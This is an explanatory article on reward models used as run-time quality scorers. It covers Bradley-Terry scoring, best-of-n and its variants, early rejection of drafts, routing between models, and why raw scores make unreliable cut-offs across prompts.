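# Reward models as run-time quality predictors, and how well their scores track human satisfaction

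## What is a reward model, and what does its score mean?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score, a single number that represents how good people would find the answer. Developers of large language models build reward models mainly for training. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025) breaks into three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions. Second, they collect people's preferences between answers and fit a reward model to them. Third, the language model answers a large set of prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

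This recipe doesn't use the reward model after training, but an operator can keep running the model to score answers while users wait for them. The language model or agent that produces those answers is then called the generator, and each score informs a decision about one particular output.

### From human choices to a number

A reward model is trained on a set of prompts, each with at least two answers and a record of which answer somebody preferred. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard format, in which one answer of each pair is labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected". The preference can also come from an answer key or another language model. For InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, labellers ranked between four and nine answers per prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. Those pairs overlap heavily, and Lambert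 notes that simply shuffling them into the training data makes the reward model overfit.

A reward model is usually an ordinary language model with a small extra layer on top. This layer turns the model's internal representation of the whole text into a single number, instead of predicting the next word.

Something has to link choices between pairs to single numbers, and the usual link is the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 method for ranking competitors from paired contests. It assumes that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

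P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

Suppose answer A scores 2.0 and answer B scores 1.0. The difference is 1.0, and 1 / (1 + e^(−1)) is 0.73, so A has a 73% chance of being the preferred answer. A difference of 3 would give 95%. Scores of 102 and 101 would also give 73%, so the scale has no natural zero.

Training adjusts the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair, the quantity that training drives down (the loss) is

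loss = −ln P(chosen beats rejected)

If the annotator in the example chose A, the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. If the annotator chose B, it is −ln 0.27, or 1.31, and the next update shrinks the gap between the two scores.

Under one set of assumptions that produces the Bradley-Terry formula, the 73% is the chance that a randomly chosen annotator prefers A. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) sets out these assumptions. Each answer has a fixed underlying value, and each annotator perceives that value plus a personal bias, then picks whichever answer looks better. The difference between an annotator's biases on the two answers follows a logistic distribution. The 73% is not the chance that A is correct or good enough to send, because both answers could be very bad.

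Sun and colleagues also point out that reward models are trained on very few comparisons per answer. Chatbot leaderboards use the same formula to rank whole models, and one leaderboard compared 130 models in more than 1.7 million matches, an average of over 26,000 per model. In reward-model training, annotators typically compare an answer with only one other, once. Its score therefore depends almost entirely on generalisation from other texts, and a running system mostly scores answers that no annotator has ever compared with anything.

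The gaps between reward model scores can imply implausibly extreme odds. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) scored 19,270 answers with Skywork-Reward-V2, an open reward model whose 8-billion-parameter Llama version led the ranking that Malik and colleagues published. The median score was 14.56, and the middle 90% of scores ran from −4.61 to 36.00. Each prompt had five answers, from generators of differing strength, and the median gap between the best and the worst was 17.93. Under the formula, that gap implies odds of about sixty million to one, which no panel of human raters could establish. The implied probability therefore deserves much less trust than the order of the five answers, which may well be right.

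### Other kinds of scorer

Researchers often use "reward model" broadly, for scorers that differ in their training data and intended use. The Bradley-Terry reward model is the clearest example of a scorer built for training language models and later used at run time.

For mathematics and other tasks with a checkable result, an outcome reward model learns from solutions labelled "correct" or "incorrect", without needing pairs, and estimates the chance that a solution is right. A process reward model scores each step of the reasoning, so it can locate where a solution goes wrong. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, trace outcome models to early "verifiers", which researchers built to rerank or filter complete solutions, so these models were used to select solutions before they were used in training. Process models are used for both,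 but the survey finds their advantage clearer when a system picks or searches among multi-step solutions than in reinforcement learning, where the model being trained can exploit noisy step scores.

Other scorers learn from what users do. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a classifier on reactions to Meta's AI assistant. It estimates the probability that a user will give a response a "Love" reaction, which is a heart emoji. Meta intended to use it to forecast whether a new version of the assistant would draw more of these reactions, and to provide a training signal. Using it to choose among answers at run time would be a new application.

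A critic scores all or part of the record of an agent's actions. In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built one for OpenHands, a coding agent, and designed it for both training and run-time use. It predicts whether a piece of work will succeed, along with 24 behavioural features such as "misunderstood intent" and "insufficient testing". A large general model labelled those features in the training data, but it was too slow and expensive to run on live work, so the team trained a small specialised model as the critic. The critics in *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026) are used only at run time, to guide six coding agents whose weights never change.

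An LLM judge is a general language model that follows written instructions to grade or compare outputs, so it needs no special training. Judges were first used to rank chatbots against each other, and developers then adopted them to produce preference data. Lambert writes that they tend to score lower than dedicated reward models on reward-model benchmarks. The gap is not large, though. In the results from Malik and colleagues, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 79.5 against 84.1 for the best Skywork model, but it scored higher on mathematics, 89.8 to 77.6.

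### What a running system does with a score

The simplest run-time use is best-of-n, in which a system samples n answers, scores them all and returns the one with the highest score. A system can also apply a cut-off to a single answer's score, and *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) lists the possible actions: show the answer, refuse, regenerate, ask the user a follow-up question, or pass the case to a human reviewer. In a cascade, the system queries one model after another until a scorer accepts an answer. *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues, 2026) predicts the score each model would earn from the prompt alone, so that a router can choose a model before any model answers. With agents, a system can use a critic's score to choose among finished attempts or stop a failing one early.

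Translation researchers were doing some of this before chat assistants were common. They have long worked on quality estimation, which rates a translation using only the source sentence and the translation itself, because a running system has no human reference to compare against. *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (2022) generated lists of candidate translations and chose among them with learned quality metrics, some of which needed no reference. Across four datasets, this beat the standard practice of searching for the most probable translation, according to both automatic metrics and human assessors. The human ratings are stronger evidence, since a system that selects by one automatic metric will tend to score well on similar ones. Later work built quality estimation into the translation system. The model in *Quality-Aware Translation Models* (2023) estimates the quality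 of its own output, and *Quality-Aware Decoding* (2025) applies a quality estimate token by token during translation.

RLHF developed separately, first in games and robotics (2017), then in summarisation (2020) and InstructGPT (2022). In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) argues that reward models and evaluation metrics do the same job, but that their researchers seldom read each other's work. Fewer than 10% of citations are between the two fields. Gehrmann tested CometKiwi, a 550-million-parameter translation quality estimator from 2022, on the hard portion of a reward-model benchmark. It picked the better English-to-Chinese translation 86% of the time, compared with 80% for GPT-4o, but for Chinese to English it scored 59% to GPT-4o's 77%. The older metric is therefore not a general replacement, but tests of reward models on translation should have included it.

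### Three levels of agreement

A reward model's scores can agree with human judgement in at least three ways. Within-prompt agreement means that the scores rank several answers to one prompt in the same order as people do. Across-prompt agreement means that they do so for answers to different prompts. Model-level agreement means that they do so for whole models, using each model's average score. In *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024) define all three formally and find that changing the level changes which automatic metric comes out best.

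The invented scores below show how much the levels can differ. Two models each answer three prompts, and each answer is rated out of ten by people and scored by two scorers.

| Prompt | Answer from | People's rating | Scorer 1 | Scorer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model A | 9 | 2 | 8 |
| 1 | Model B | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | Model A | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | Model B | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 3 | Model A | 2 | 7 | 4 |
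| 3 | Model B | 3 | 8 | −1 |
| Average | Model A | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Average | Model B | 5 | 4 | 5 |

Scorer 1 gives the better answer the higher score on every prompt, but it ranks the prompts in reverse order. With a cut-off of 5, it would block both excellent answers to prompt 1 and release both poor answers to prompt 3. Scorer 2 ranks the prompts correctly but gives the worse answer the higher score each time. Both scorers rank model A above model B overall, as people do, and Scorer 2's averages match the human averages exactly. However, ordering the answers correctly within every prompt doesn't guarantee the right averages. If Scorer 1 had given model B's last answer a 15 instead of an 8, its order on each prompt would be unchanged, but model B would have the higher average.

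Real scorers can also differ in how well they compare answers within a prompt and across prompts. One of the "sentinel" translation metrics in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) is deliberately given only the source text. It therefore gives every translation of a passage the same score and cannot rank them, though its scores can still reflect that some passages are harder than others. In *Poolwise* (2026), Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained matched reward models on the same data, pooled the answers to 1,123 prompts, and had each model keep the top-scoring 30%. At the larger of two sizes, a model that learned nothing about each prompt's average rating was the best at ordering answers within a prompt, with 76.1% of pairs right against 75.3% for a model that did learn the averages. Yet human annotators had rated the answers it kept 0.118 points lower, on a scale from 0 to 4, than those the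 other model kept. Both differences are small, but the difference in ratings had the same sign in every matched pair of training runs.

Model-level agreement is generally the easiest to get, because averaging over many prompts cancels out errors on single answers. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), a large study of human evaluation in translation, found much lower correlations with human judgement for single passages than for whole systems. High model-level agreement is therefore weak evidence that a scorer can judge a single answer.

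Best-of-n requires only within-prompt agreement, because all the candidates answer the same prompt. Holding back poor answers and running a cascade both require across-prompt agreement, because one cut-off has to work for every prompt. A router that compares two models on one prompt requires within-prompt agreement, but that agreement must hold between answers from different models, and Hasanaliyev and colleagues describe reward models as built to rank samples from a single model. If the router also weighs quality against cost, a one-point gap has to mean roughly the same on every prompt. Choosing one default model for everybody, or deciding whether to release a new version, requires model-level agreement. For agents, picking the best of several finished attempts at a task requires within-prompt agreement, while abandoning a lone attempt because its score is low requires across-prompt agreement.

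### Stand-ins for satisfaction

The human ratings in the table are themselves only a proxy. Operators want to know how well an output served the person who asked for it, which nobody observes directly. One proxy is ratings from paid annotators, who follow written guidelines and judge prompts that are not their own. Han and colleagues object that these annotators may not share the priorities of everyday users. Their alternatives are signals from the users themselves: thumbs up or down, whether the conversation continues, the mood of the next message, and whether the person comes back the next day. They state that they do not claim to optimise true satisfaction.

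The team chose heart reactions as its signal, which users leave on roughly 0.1% of messages. Hearts cluster in personal writing, recommendations and bonding with the AI, and users often leave them to end a conversation warmly. Users rarely give hearts to refusals, so the classifier sometimes gives appropriate refusals low scores. The team did find that a rise of ten percentage points in a new user's share of heart reactions was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. But returning is also an imperfect measure of satisfaction, because people return to products for other reasons. Any gap between the score and satisfaction matters more once a system is optimized for higher scores.

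Coding agents leave more tangible evidence, but it is also hard to interpret. A developer may merge the agent's changes, but Wang and colleagues note that several conversations can feed one merge, and that users may undo the agent's work or add their own fixes first. Star ratings can reflect surface impressions or an accidental click, and bugs may appear only after the rating. The team prefers to measure code survival, the fraction of the lines written in one stretch of agent work that remain in the final merged version. This assigns credit more finely than a merge does, but only 4% of their 151,837 stretches of real-world work had a survival label. A stretch in which the agent commits no code gets no label, even if the agent answered a question well.

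## How does a running system choose among answers by score?

In best-of-n, the system sends one prompt to the generator n times, sampling with enough randomness that the drafts differ, and returns the draft that the reward model scores highest. The generator's weights don't change and n is the only setting, so an operator can choose a different n for each request. Sun, Haider and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection*, put practical values of n between 4 and 128.

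In *StoryAlign* (2026), Llama-3.1-70B wrote 16 stories for each of about 100 premises, and several reward models each picked one story per premise. In head-to-head comparisons judged by human rankings, the paper's own 8-billion-parameter reward model picked the worse story less than 30% of the time.

The system's choice depends only on the order of the scores. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, note that multiplying all the scores by a positive number leaves the choice unchanged. The implausibly large gaps between Skywork's scores therefore don't matter here, as long as the scores rank the drafts correctly.

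### How far the answers move from the generator's own

Best-of-n returns some answers more often than the generator would write them, and others less often. KL divergence measures this shift. For each answer that best-of-n returns, take the logarithm of how much more likely best-of-n was to return it than the generator was to write it, then average over returned answers. Developers generally want a small divergence, because it implies that the generator's other abilities largely survive. The usual formula is

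KL divergence = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Each possible answer has a position u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the generator's answers that score no higher. An ordinary draft is equally likely to land anywhere in that range, while the best of n drafts has density n·u^(n−1), which is concentrated near 1. The divergence is the average of ln(n·u^(n−1)) over best-of-n drafts, or ln n plus (n − 1) times the average of ln u. That average of ln u is −1/n, so the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

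The formula gives 0.64 for n = 4, 1.84 for n = 16 and 3.17 for n = 64. Quadrupling n adds at most ln 4 (about 1.39), so the answers drift slowly even when the number of drafts grows fast.

Researchers treated the formula as exact for several years, until *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) showed that it is only an upper bound. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) shows that the formula is exact if no two answers share a score and the scores form a continuous distribution, which requires infinitely many possible answers. A language model with a length limit can write only finitely many texts, so the true divergence is always lower than the formula gives. The difference is negligible when the generator is unlikely to write the same answer twice in n attempts, as with a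 page of prose, but it can be large for short answers. If a generator says "yes" and "no" equally often, the divergence cannot exceed ln 2, or about 0.69, however large n is.

### What a noisy scorer buys

How much better the returned answer is depends on how well scores track quality among drafts for the same prompt. Suppose that score and true quality are jointly normal for each prompt, with correlation ρ, and measure both in standard deviations from that prompt's average. Then

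quality = ρ × score + remainder

where the remainder averages zero and is independent of the score. Choosing the top score does nothing to the remainder, so the expected quality of the chosen draft is ρ times the expected highest score. For n standard normal scores, that highest score averages 1.03 when n = 4, 1.77 when n = 16 and 2.34 when n = 64. The table gives the resulting gain over a single draft, in standard deviations of quality.

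| Correlation ρ | n = 4 | n = 16 | n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.88 | 1.17 |
| 0.8 | 0.82 | 1.41 | 1.87 |

Even a mediocre scorer is useful. With ρ = 0.5 and 16 drafts, the expected gain of 0.88 corresponds to an answer better than about 81% of the generator's ordinary ones. But improving the scorer can help more than adding drafts. Four drafts at ρ = 0.8 give a larger gain than 64 drafts at ρ = 0.3, and the weaker scorer would need about 200 drafts to match it.

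Even with perfect scoring, the best of n drafts beats one fresh draft at most n/(n + 1) of the time, because it loses whenever the fresh draft is the best of all n + 1. Beirami and colleagues derive this bound, which is 80% for n = 4 and 94% for n = 16. Mroueh bounds the gain in score that any method can achieve at a given KL divergence. For normally distributed scores, the bound is the square root of twice the divergence: 1.13, 1.92 and 2.52 standard deviations at the divergences of best-of-4, best-of-16 and best-of-64. Best-of-n achieves more than 90% of the bound in all three cases, so a better selection rule could raise the score only slightly, and the larger losses come from the imperfect correlation between scores and human satisfaction.

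The table gives gains in standard deviations of quality, so the actual gain depends on how much the drafts differ. If a generator writes 16 nearly identical drafts, one standard deviation is tiny and so is the gain. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) notes that, for problems with checkable answers, more samples raise the chance that at least one is correct, but the system returns that one only if its selector is reliable.

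The normal model also assumes that the correlation holds among the very highest scores. With real scorers it can fail there, so that quality falls when n becomes too large. Sriraman and Block prove that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is still optimal for win rate if the reward model orders typical pairs of answers well, although earlier theory had found it suboptimal for average true reward. Win rate seems the more relevant target when people's choices between answers are the only evidence of quality, but an operator still has to find the right n.

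### Softer choices

Soft best-of-n also samples and scores n drafts, but then picks one at random, with higher-scoring drafts more likely. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) defines the probability of picking draft i as

P(draft i) = e^(score of i / λ) / (sum of e^(score / λ) over all n drafts)

The temperature λ controls how strongly scores influence the choice. If three drafts score 2, 1 and 0, the system picks them 67%, 24% and 9% of the time at a temperature of 1. At 0.25, it picks the top draft 98% of the time. As λ approaches zero, the method becomes ordinary best-of-n, and as λ grows, the drafts become equally likely to be picked. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) uses λ for the inverse temperature, so larger values there favor high-scoring drafts more strongly.

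The size of the gaps between scores now matters. Multiplying every score by ten has the same effect as dividing the temperature λ by ten, so an operator has to set λ separately for each reward model. Skywork's scores are widely spread, so a temperature of 1 would usually give nearly the same results as ordinary best-of-n.

Soft best-of-n approximates a theoretical optimum. For any given KL divergence from the generator, the highest possible average score comes from reweighting the generator's whole distribution by e^(score/λ), where λ is the temperature. Sampling exactly from the reweighted distribution is impractical, because the system would have to add up the scores of every possible continuation before choosing each word. The approximation error shrinks in proportion to 1/n. For scores between 0 and 1, the paper bounds this error, measured as a KL divergence, by sinh²(1/(2λ))/n. With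 16 drafts, the bound is 0.09 at a temperature of 0.5 but 344 at a temperature of 0.1, which is too large to guarantee anything.

Khalaf and colleagues propose a simpler alternative, best-of-Poisson. The system draws a number from a Poisson distribution, adds one, and runs ordinary best-of-n with that many drafts. If scores are uniformly distributed, this needs at most 0.007 more KL divergence than the ideal distribution to reach the same average score. Both methods let an operator adjust how strongly the system favors high scores in finer steps than changing n allows, since n must be a whole number. This control is useful mainly when the top scores may be unreliable.

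### Scoring unfinished drafts

Best-of-n uses most of its computation on drafts that it then discards. Speculative rejection, introduced by Sun, Haider and colleagues, reduces this waste by abandoning weak drafts early. The system starts more drafts than its graphics processor (GPU) has the memory to finish. When memory is nearly full, the reward model scores the unfinished drafts, and the system drops a fixed fraction of them, such as the lowest-scoring half. It continues the rest, repeats the cut whenever memory runs short, and returns the finished draft with the highest score.

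Dropping weak drafts early works only if early scores predict final ones. In one test, the team generated 1,000 answers to a request for help with hacking into a bank account. An answer that opened by refusing scored 2.92 partway through and 8.19 at the end, while one that began to explain the method scored −1.88 and then −0.50. Dropping every draft that was behind the eventual winner after 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) would have saved about 85.5% of the tokens. That cut-off can't be known in advance, so a live system drops a fixed fraction of drafts instead.

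With Llama-3-8B as generator and a 7-billion-parameter reward model, speculative rejection on one GPU reached scores that best-of-n needed 16 to 32 GPUs to match. Some of that difference may come from better software, since the team wrote an optimised system for its own method and ran best-of-n on a standard library. GPT-4-Turbo judged the quality of both methods' answers by comparing them with those of best-of-120. Averaged over three generators, speculative rejection won 66% of comparisons and best-of-3,840 won 63%, but with Mistral-7B as generator, speculative rejection won 69% and best-of-3,840 won 76%.

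When a system rejects weak drafts affects both its accuracy and how much computation it uses. In multi-step reasoning tasks, *Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling* (2025) found a correlation of about 0.78 between drafts' scores after 32 tokens and their full scores. If the scores are jointly normal, the partial scores put roughly one pair of drafts in five in the wrong order. Waiting for 64 tokens gave higher accuracy and used less computation overall, because fewer weak drafts were completed. *Selective Regenerative Decoding* (2026) notes that rejection is also permanent, so the system loses any draft that would have recovered from a bad start.

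Guided decoding uses scores of partial answers to build a single answer. In its blockwise form, the generator writes several candidates for the next stretch of text, the reward model scores the answer so far with each candidate attached, and the system continues from the best one. This can be more efficient than choosing among complete drafts. Suppose an answer has four independent parts, each good half the time, and the scorer is perfect. Four complete drafts include at least one with all parts good 23% of the time. Choosing each part from four candidates produces four good parts 77% of the time, with the same amount of generated text. Beirami and colleagues report that blockwise selection generally reaches similar trade-offs between score and divergence with about a tenth as many candidates per choice.

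In real text, the parts depend on each other, and a sound opening can still lead to a poor answer. Most reward models have also been trained only on complete answers. For mathematics, *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) used a 7-billion-parameter model trained to find errors in reasoning, but for helpfulness and harmlessness it applied a general preference model to partial text. A model trained to predict the final score from an unfinished draft would be more suitable, and Sun, Haider and colleagues suggest it would also improve speculative rejection.

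### Drafts from several models

The drafts can also come from different models. ROBON, short for Routed Online Best-of-n, selects which model generates the next draft as it runs. In *ROBON*, Geuter and Kornhardt (2025) describe a version with four models, each of which starts by generating one draft. The system estimates how much each waiting draft would add to the set already kept, based on the draft's reward score and how many kept drafts reach the same final answer. It keeps the draft that would add the most, and only the model that produced it generates another. Once the models have generated n drafts in total, the system returns the highest-scoring draft it has kept.

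Raw scores were not comparable between models, so Geuter and Kornhardt converted each score into a percentile among the same model's past answers. Without this step, ROBON did no better than the average of the four models running best-of-n alone. But the conversion also erases real differences in quality, because the median answers of a strong model and a weak model both become 0.5. It therefore suits models of similar ability.

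Averaged over five reasoning benchmarks, ROBON matched the single models at 16 drafts, with 54.8% accuracy. At 256 drafts it reached 58.1%, while the best single model reached 56.4%. That gain is modest, since each figure is uncertain by about 1.2 points, and ROBON fell behind with only four drafts. It also has to wait for each choice before requesting the next draft, so it can take up to n times as long as parallel best-of-n. Because it counts matching answers, it only works on tasks with short, comparable results.

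Some selectors compare drafts directly instead of scoring each one. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) trains small reasoning models to read all the drafts and pick the best. This method doesn't need scores on a common scale, but the selector has to fit every draft into its input and write out its reasoning.

### What developers have said about using it

Best-of-n has been used in preference-based language modelling almost from the start. Beirami and colleagues cite two early examples from OpenAI, its 2020 work on summarisation and WebGPT, a 2021 system that searched the web to answer questions.

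Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (February 2025) describes an experiment where a learned scoring model chose among parallel attempts by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With computation equivalent to 256 samples, Claude scored 84.8% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and accuracy kept improving beyond the point where majority voting levelled off. Anthropic said the released model did not have this feature.

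That May, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 4* described a similar procedure for SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real software problems. The company sampled several attempts, discarded those that broke the project's visible tests, and used an internal scoring model to choose from the rest. Opus 4 rose from 72.5% to 79.4% and Sonnet 4 from 72.7% to 80.2%. In September, Anthropic reported a rise from 77.2% to 82.0% for Sonnet 4.5 with the same method. These figures don't separate the effect of the scoring model from the effects of the test filter and the extra attempts. All Hands AI, which develops the OpenHands coding agent, also combined test filtering with a critic and reported a rise from 60.6% to 66.4% with five attempts.

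The Anthropic results come from benchmark runs. Interconnects' *Claude 4 and Anthropic's bet on code* called their presentation arguably misleading, because users could not access the version that produced the higher scores. The results are good evidence that Anthropic had a scorer worth using, but they provide no evidence that it ran one on customers' requests. The chat app Chai, by contrast, has tested score-based selection on live users.

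In 2026 the Chinese developer MiniMax used scores to guide a longer search for mathematical proofs. In *MaxProof*, its M3 model writes a pool of candidate proofs, a verifier scores them, and the system selects the best for the next round, in which M3 repairs or rewrites them using summaries of the other candidates. With this method M3 passed the human gold-medal threshold on problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad. MiniMax had also trained M3 to find and repair errors in proofs, so score-based selection was only part of the reason for that result.

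### The cost compared with training

Generating the candidates usually takes the most compute. *StarOR* (2026) measured this on problems where a model writes an optimisation program. Going from 2 candidates to 32 raised the average output about 16-fold, from 8,600 tokens to 141,800. The time per problem less than tripled, from 37 to 104 seconds, because the candidates ran in parallel. *StarOR* chose answers by consensus, so these figures don't include running a reward model.

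Generating drafts in parallel keeps the delay down only while there is enough hardware. Sun, Haider and colleagues could fit 120 drafts on one GPU, and running 480 on that GPU would have taken four times as long. Users also can't read an answer as the system generates it, because the system has to choose a draft before it can show any text.

Scoring a draft takes less compute than generating one, because the reward model processes the draft in one pass and generates no text. The arithmetic per token is roughly proportional to a model's size, so the 8-billion-parameter scorer in *StoryAlign* would add about 11% to the work of its 70-billion-parameter generator. A selector that writes out its reasoning takes more compute, as does guided decoding, which calls the scorer repeatedly and pauses the generator each time.

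Best-of-n and training on the scores both need a reward model, so both require collecting preferences. Best-of-n avoids the training run and lets an operator replace the scorer without changing the generator. But it generates n drafts for every request, whereas a trained model generates one. If a training run took as much compute as generating and scoring three million drafts, training would use less compute overall than best-of-16 after 200,000 requests, because best-of-16 needs 15 extra drafts per request.

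Best-of-n also needs many drafts to shift a generator's output far from what it would otherwise produce. Under the KL formula, a divergence of 10 takes about 60,000 drafts per prompt. Sun, Haider and colleagues estimate that matching the best training methods may take between 1,000 and 60,000, far too many for ordinary requests. Training can shift the output further without adding computation to later answers. Developers can also combine the two. Meta used best-of-n to produce answers and then fine-tuned Llama 2 on them, so it needed the extra drafts only during training.

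## Can a single score show that an answer is good enough?

Best-of-n always returns an answer, even when all n drafts are bad, so a system that should hold back bad answers also needs a cut-off. A cut-off on the raw score of a Bradley-Terry reward model is unsound, because training doesn't determine how scores on different prompts compare.

### Why the zero point is arbitrary

Let c(x) be any function of the prompt x, and add c(x) to the score of every answer to that prompt. For two answers A and B to the same prompt,

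(score of A + c(x)) − (score of B + c(x)) = score of A − score of B

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two answers' scores, so adding the same number to every score for a prompt changes neither the predicted preference nor the loss. Comparisons within prompts therefore can't show whether the original scores or the shifted ones are right. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, proves the same point and warns against interpreting a raw score as an absolute measure of quality.

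Suppose annotators preferred A to B on one prompt and C to D on another, and two reward models give scores that differ only by a shift.

| Prompt | Answer | Original score | c(x) | Shifted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| 1 | B | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| 2 | C | 2 | +2 | 4 |
| 2 | D | 0 | +2 | 2 |

Both models score the preferred answer 2 points higher on each prompt, so both give it an 88% chance of winning and have a loss of 0.13 per pair. Best-of-n would return A and C with either model. But with a cut-off of 1.5, the original model releases A and C, while the shifted model releases C and D. If D is a bad answer, the shifted model releases it and blocks A, even though both models fit the training data equally well.

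Sun and colleagues prove that, with enough comparisons, a Bradley-Terry reward model converges to the true values up to an additive constant. If annotators only compare answers to the same prompt, that constant can differ between prompts. Sun and colleagues argue for also comparing answers to different prompts, because the gaps in quality tend to be larger and annotators then make fewer mistakes. Training on these comparisons would also penalise arbitrary shifts in score between prompts, since the constants would no longer cancel. However, annotators would have to decide whether a good poem is better than a good answer about tax, which may not be a meaningful question.

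### What trained reward models do across prompts

Training allows all the scores for a prompt to shift by an arbitrary amount, but a real network may not learn such shifts. It uses the same weights for every prompt, so a feature that marks good answers on one prompt, such as relevance, can also raise scores on others.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested whether a reward model's score can identify good answers, using six open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Three were trained on preference pairs and three on ratings. They had each model score four answers to each of 378 prompts from HelpSteer, a dataset with human helpfulness ratings from 0 to 4, then kept the 30% of all answers that the model scored highest. The average human rating of the kept answers was between 3.20 and 3.33, depending on the model. Random selection would have given 2.83, and selecting by the human ratings themselves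 would have given 3.73. Selecting by model score therefore achieved roughly 40% to 55% of the possible gain over random selection.

The researchers then subtracted from each score the average score of 12 other answers to the same prompt. This keeps the order of answers within each prompt but removes much of the difference between prompts. The average rating of the kept answers fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points, and it fell most for two Skywork models trained on preference pairs. So the differences in these two models' scores from prompt to prompt carried information about quality, even though the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't require them to.

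In the same experiments, however, nearly all of the shortfall came from comparing answers across prompts, which a cut-off requires. If each model had kept its ranking of answers within each prompt but divided the places among prompts as well as possible, the average rating would have risen by 0.36 to 0.48 points. Correcting the rankings within prompts would then have added less than 0.06 points.

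Scores also varied between prompts much more than human ratings did. On HelpSteer2, a later dataset, differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variance in scores but almost none of the variance in human ratings. A single cut-off would therefore release more answers on some prompts than on others, even though raters saw almost no difference in quality between prompts.

### Ranking an answer against the generator's own

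In *InfAlign*, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025) used a reward model trained on helpfulness preferences to score 100 answers to each of ten prompts, then plotted each answer's score against its rank among the 100. The relation between score and rank varied by prompt, so the same score could belong to a top answer on one prompt and a middling one on another.

The team calls this miscalibration, but the scores may still be right. If a generator writes mostly excellent answers to an easy prompt and mostly poor ones to a hard prompt, the same score would correspond to different ranks on the two prompts even if it measured quality perfectly.

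To address this, the team replaces an answer's score with the share of the generator's own answers that it outscores, counting ties as half. This share is the position u from the calculation of best-of-n's KL divergence. Adding c(x) to all the scores for a prompt doesn't change their ranks, and neither does any rescaling that preserves their order.

Estimating a rank requires samples. With 100 samples for a prompt, the paper's error bound places every estimated rank within 0.14 of its true value with 95% probability. With 16 samples, the margin is 0.34. The team generated samples in advance for a set of training prompts and used the ranks to train generators for best-of-n. Under best-of-n, these generators had win rates up to 3% higher on helpfulness and up to 8% higher on summarisation than the best competing methods. A live system would have to generate comparison samples for each new prompt.

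A rank can't show that the whole batch is bad. For every prompt, the true ranks of the generator's answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, apart from ties. A cut-off of 0.9 therefore passes about 10% of drafts, whether the generator writes only excellent answers or only wrong ones. With 16 drafts, at least one passes 81% of the time, even on a question the generator can't answer. Converting scores to ranks removes arbitrary shifts, but it also removes any real information about how well the generator handles a prompt. The subtraction experiment suggests that raw scores contain some of this information.

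### Letting annotators reject every answer

A more direct solution is to collect different data. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, propose letting annotators reject all the answers they see. Economists who model consumer choice call this an outside option. Rejection has a fixed score of 0, and the chance that an annotator picks answer i is

P(pick answer i) = e^(score of i) / (1 + sum of e^(score) over all the answers)

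The 1 in the denominator is e^0, the term for rejection, so the chance of rejecting everything is 1 divided by the same denominator. If two answers score 1 and −1, the predicted chances are 67% that annotators pick the better one, 9% that they pick the other and 24% that they reject both. Adding 2 to both scores leaves the odds between the two answers unchanged but lowers the predicted chance of rejection to 4%. Training on real rejections therefore penalises an unjustified shift in the scores.

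The score is now the logarithm of the odds that an annotator would choose the answer rather than reject every answer shown. If an annotator sees only one answer, a score of 0 means a 50% chance of acceptance and a score of 2 means 88%. Rho and Lee treat an answer as acceptable if its score is positive. The standard an answer must meet to score above zero can differ between prompts, since annotators may reject a factual answer for an error they would tolerate in a story.

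Developers can lose this anchor by rebalancing the data. Suppose annotators reject both answers in 10% of cases, and a developer resamples the data until rejection is as common as picking either answer. Under Rho and Lee's formula, every score then falls by about 1.5. An answer that 80% of annotators would accept should score 1.39 but now scores −0.12, so the system blocks it.

Even with a well-placed zero, generating more drafts raises the chance of accepting a bad one. Suppose every draft for a hard prompt is unacceptable, and the scorer wrongly gives each one a 2% chance of a positive score, independently of the others. The chance of a false acceptance is then 2% with one draft and 48% with the best of 32. In Rho and Lee's experiment, false acceptances rose from 104 with one draft to 210 with 32.

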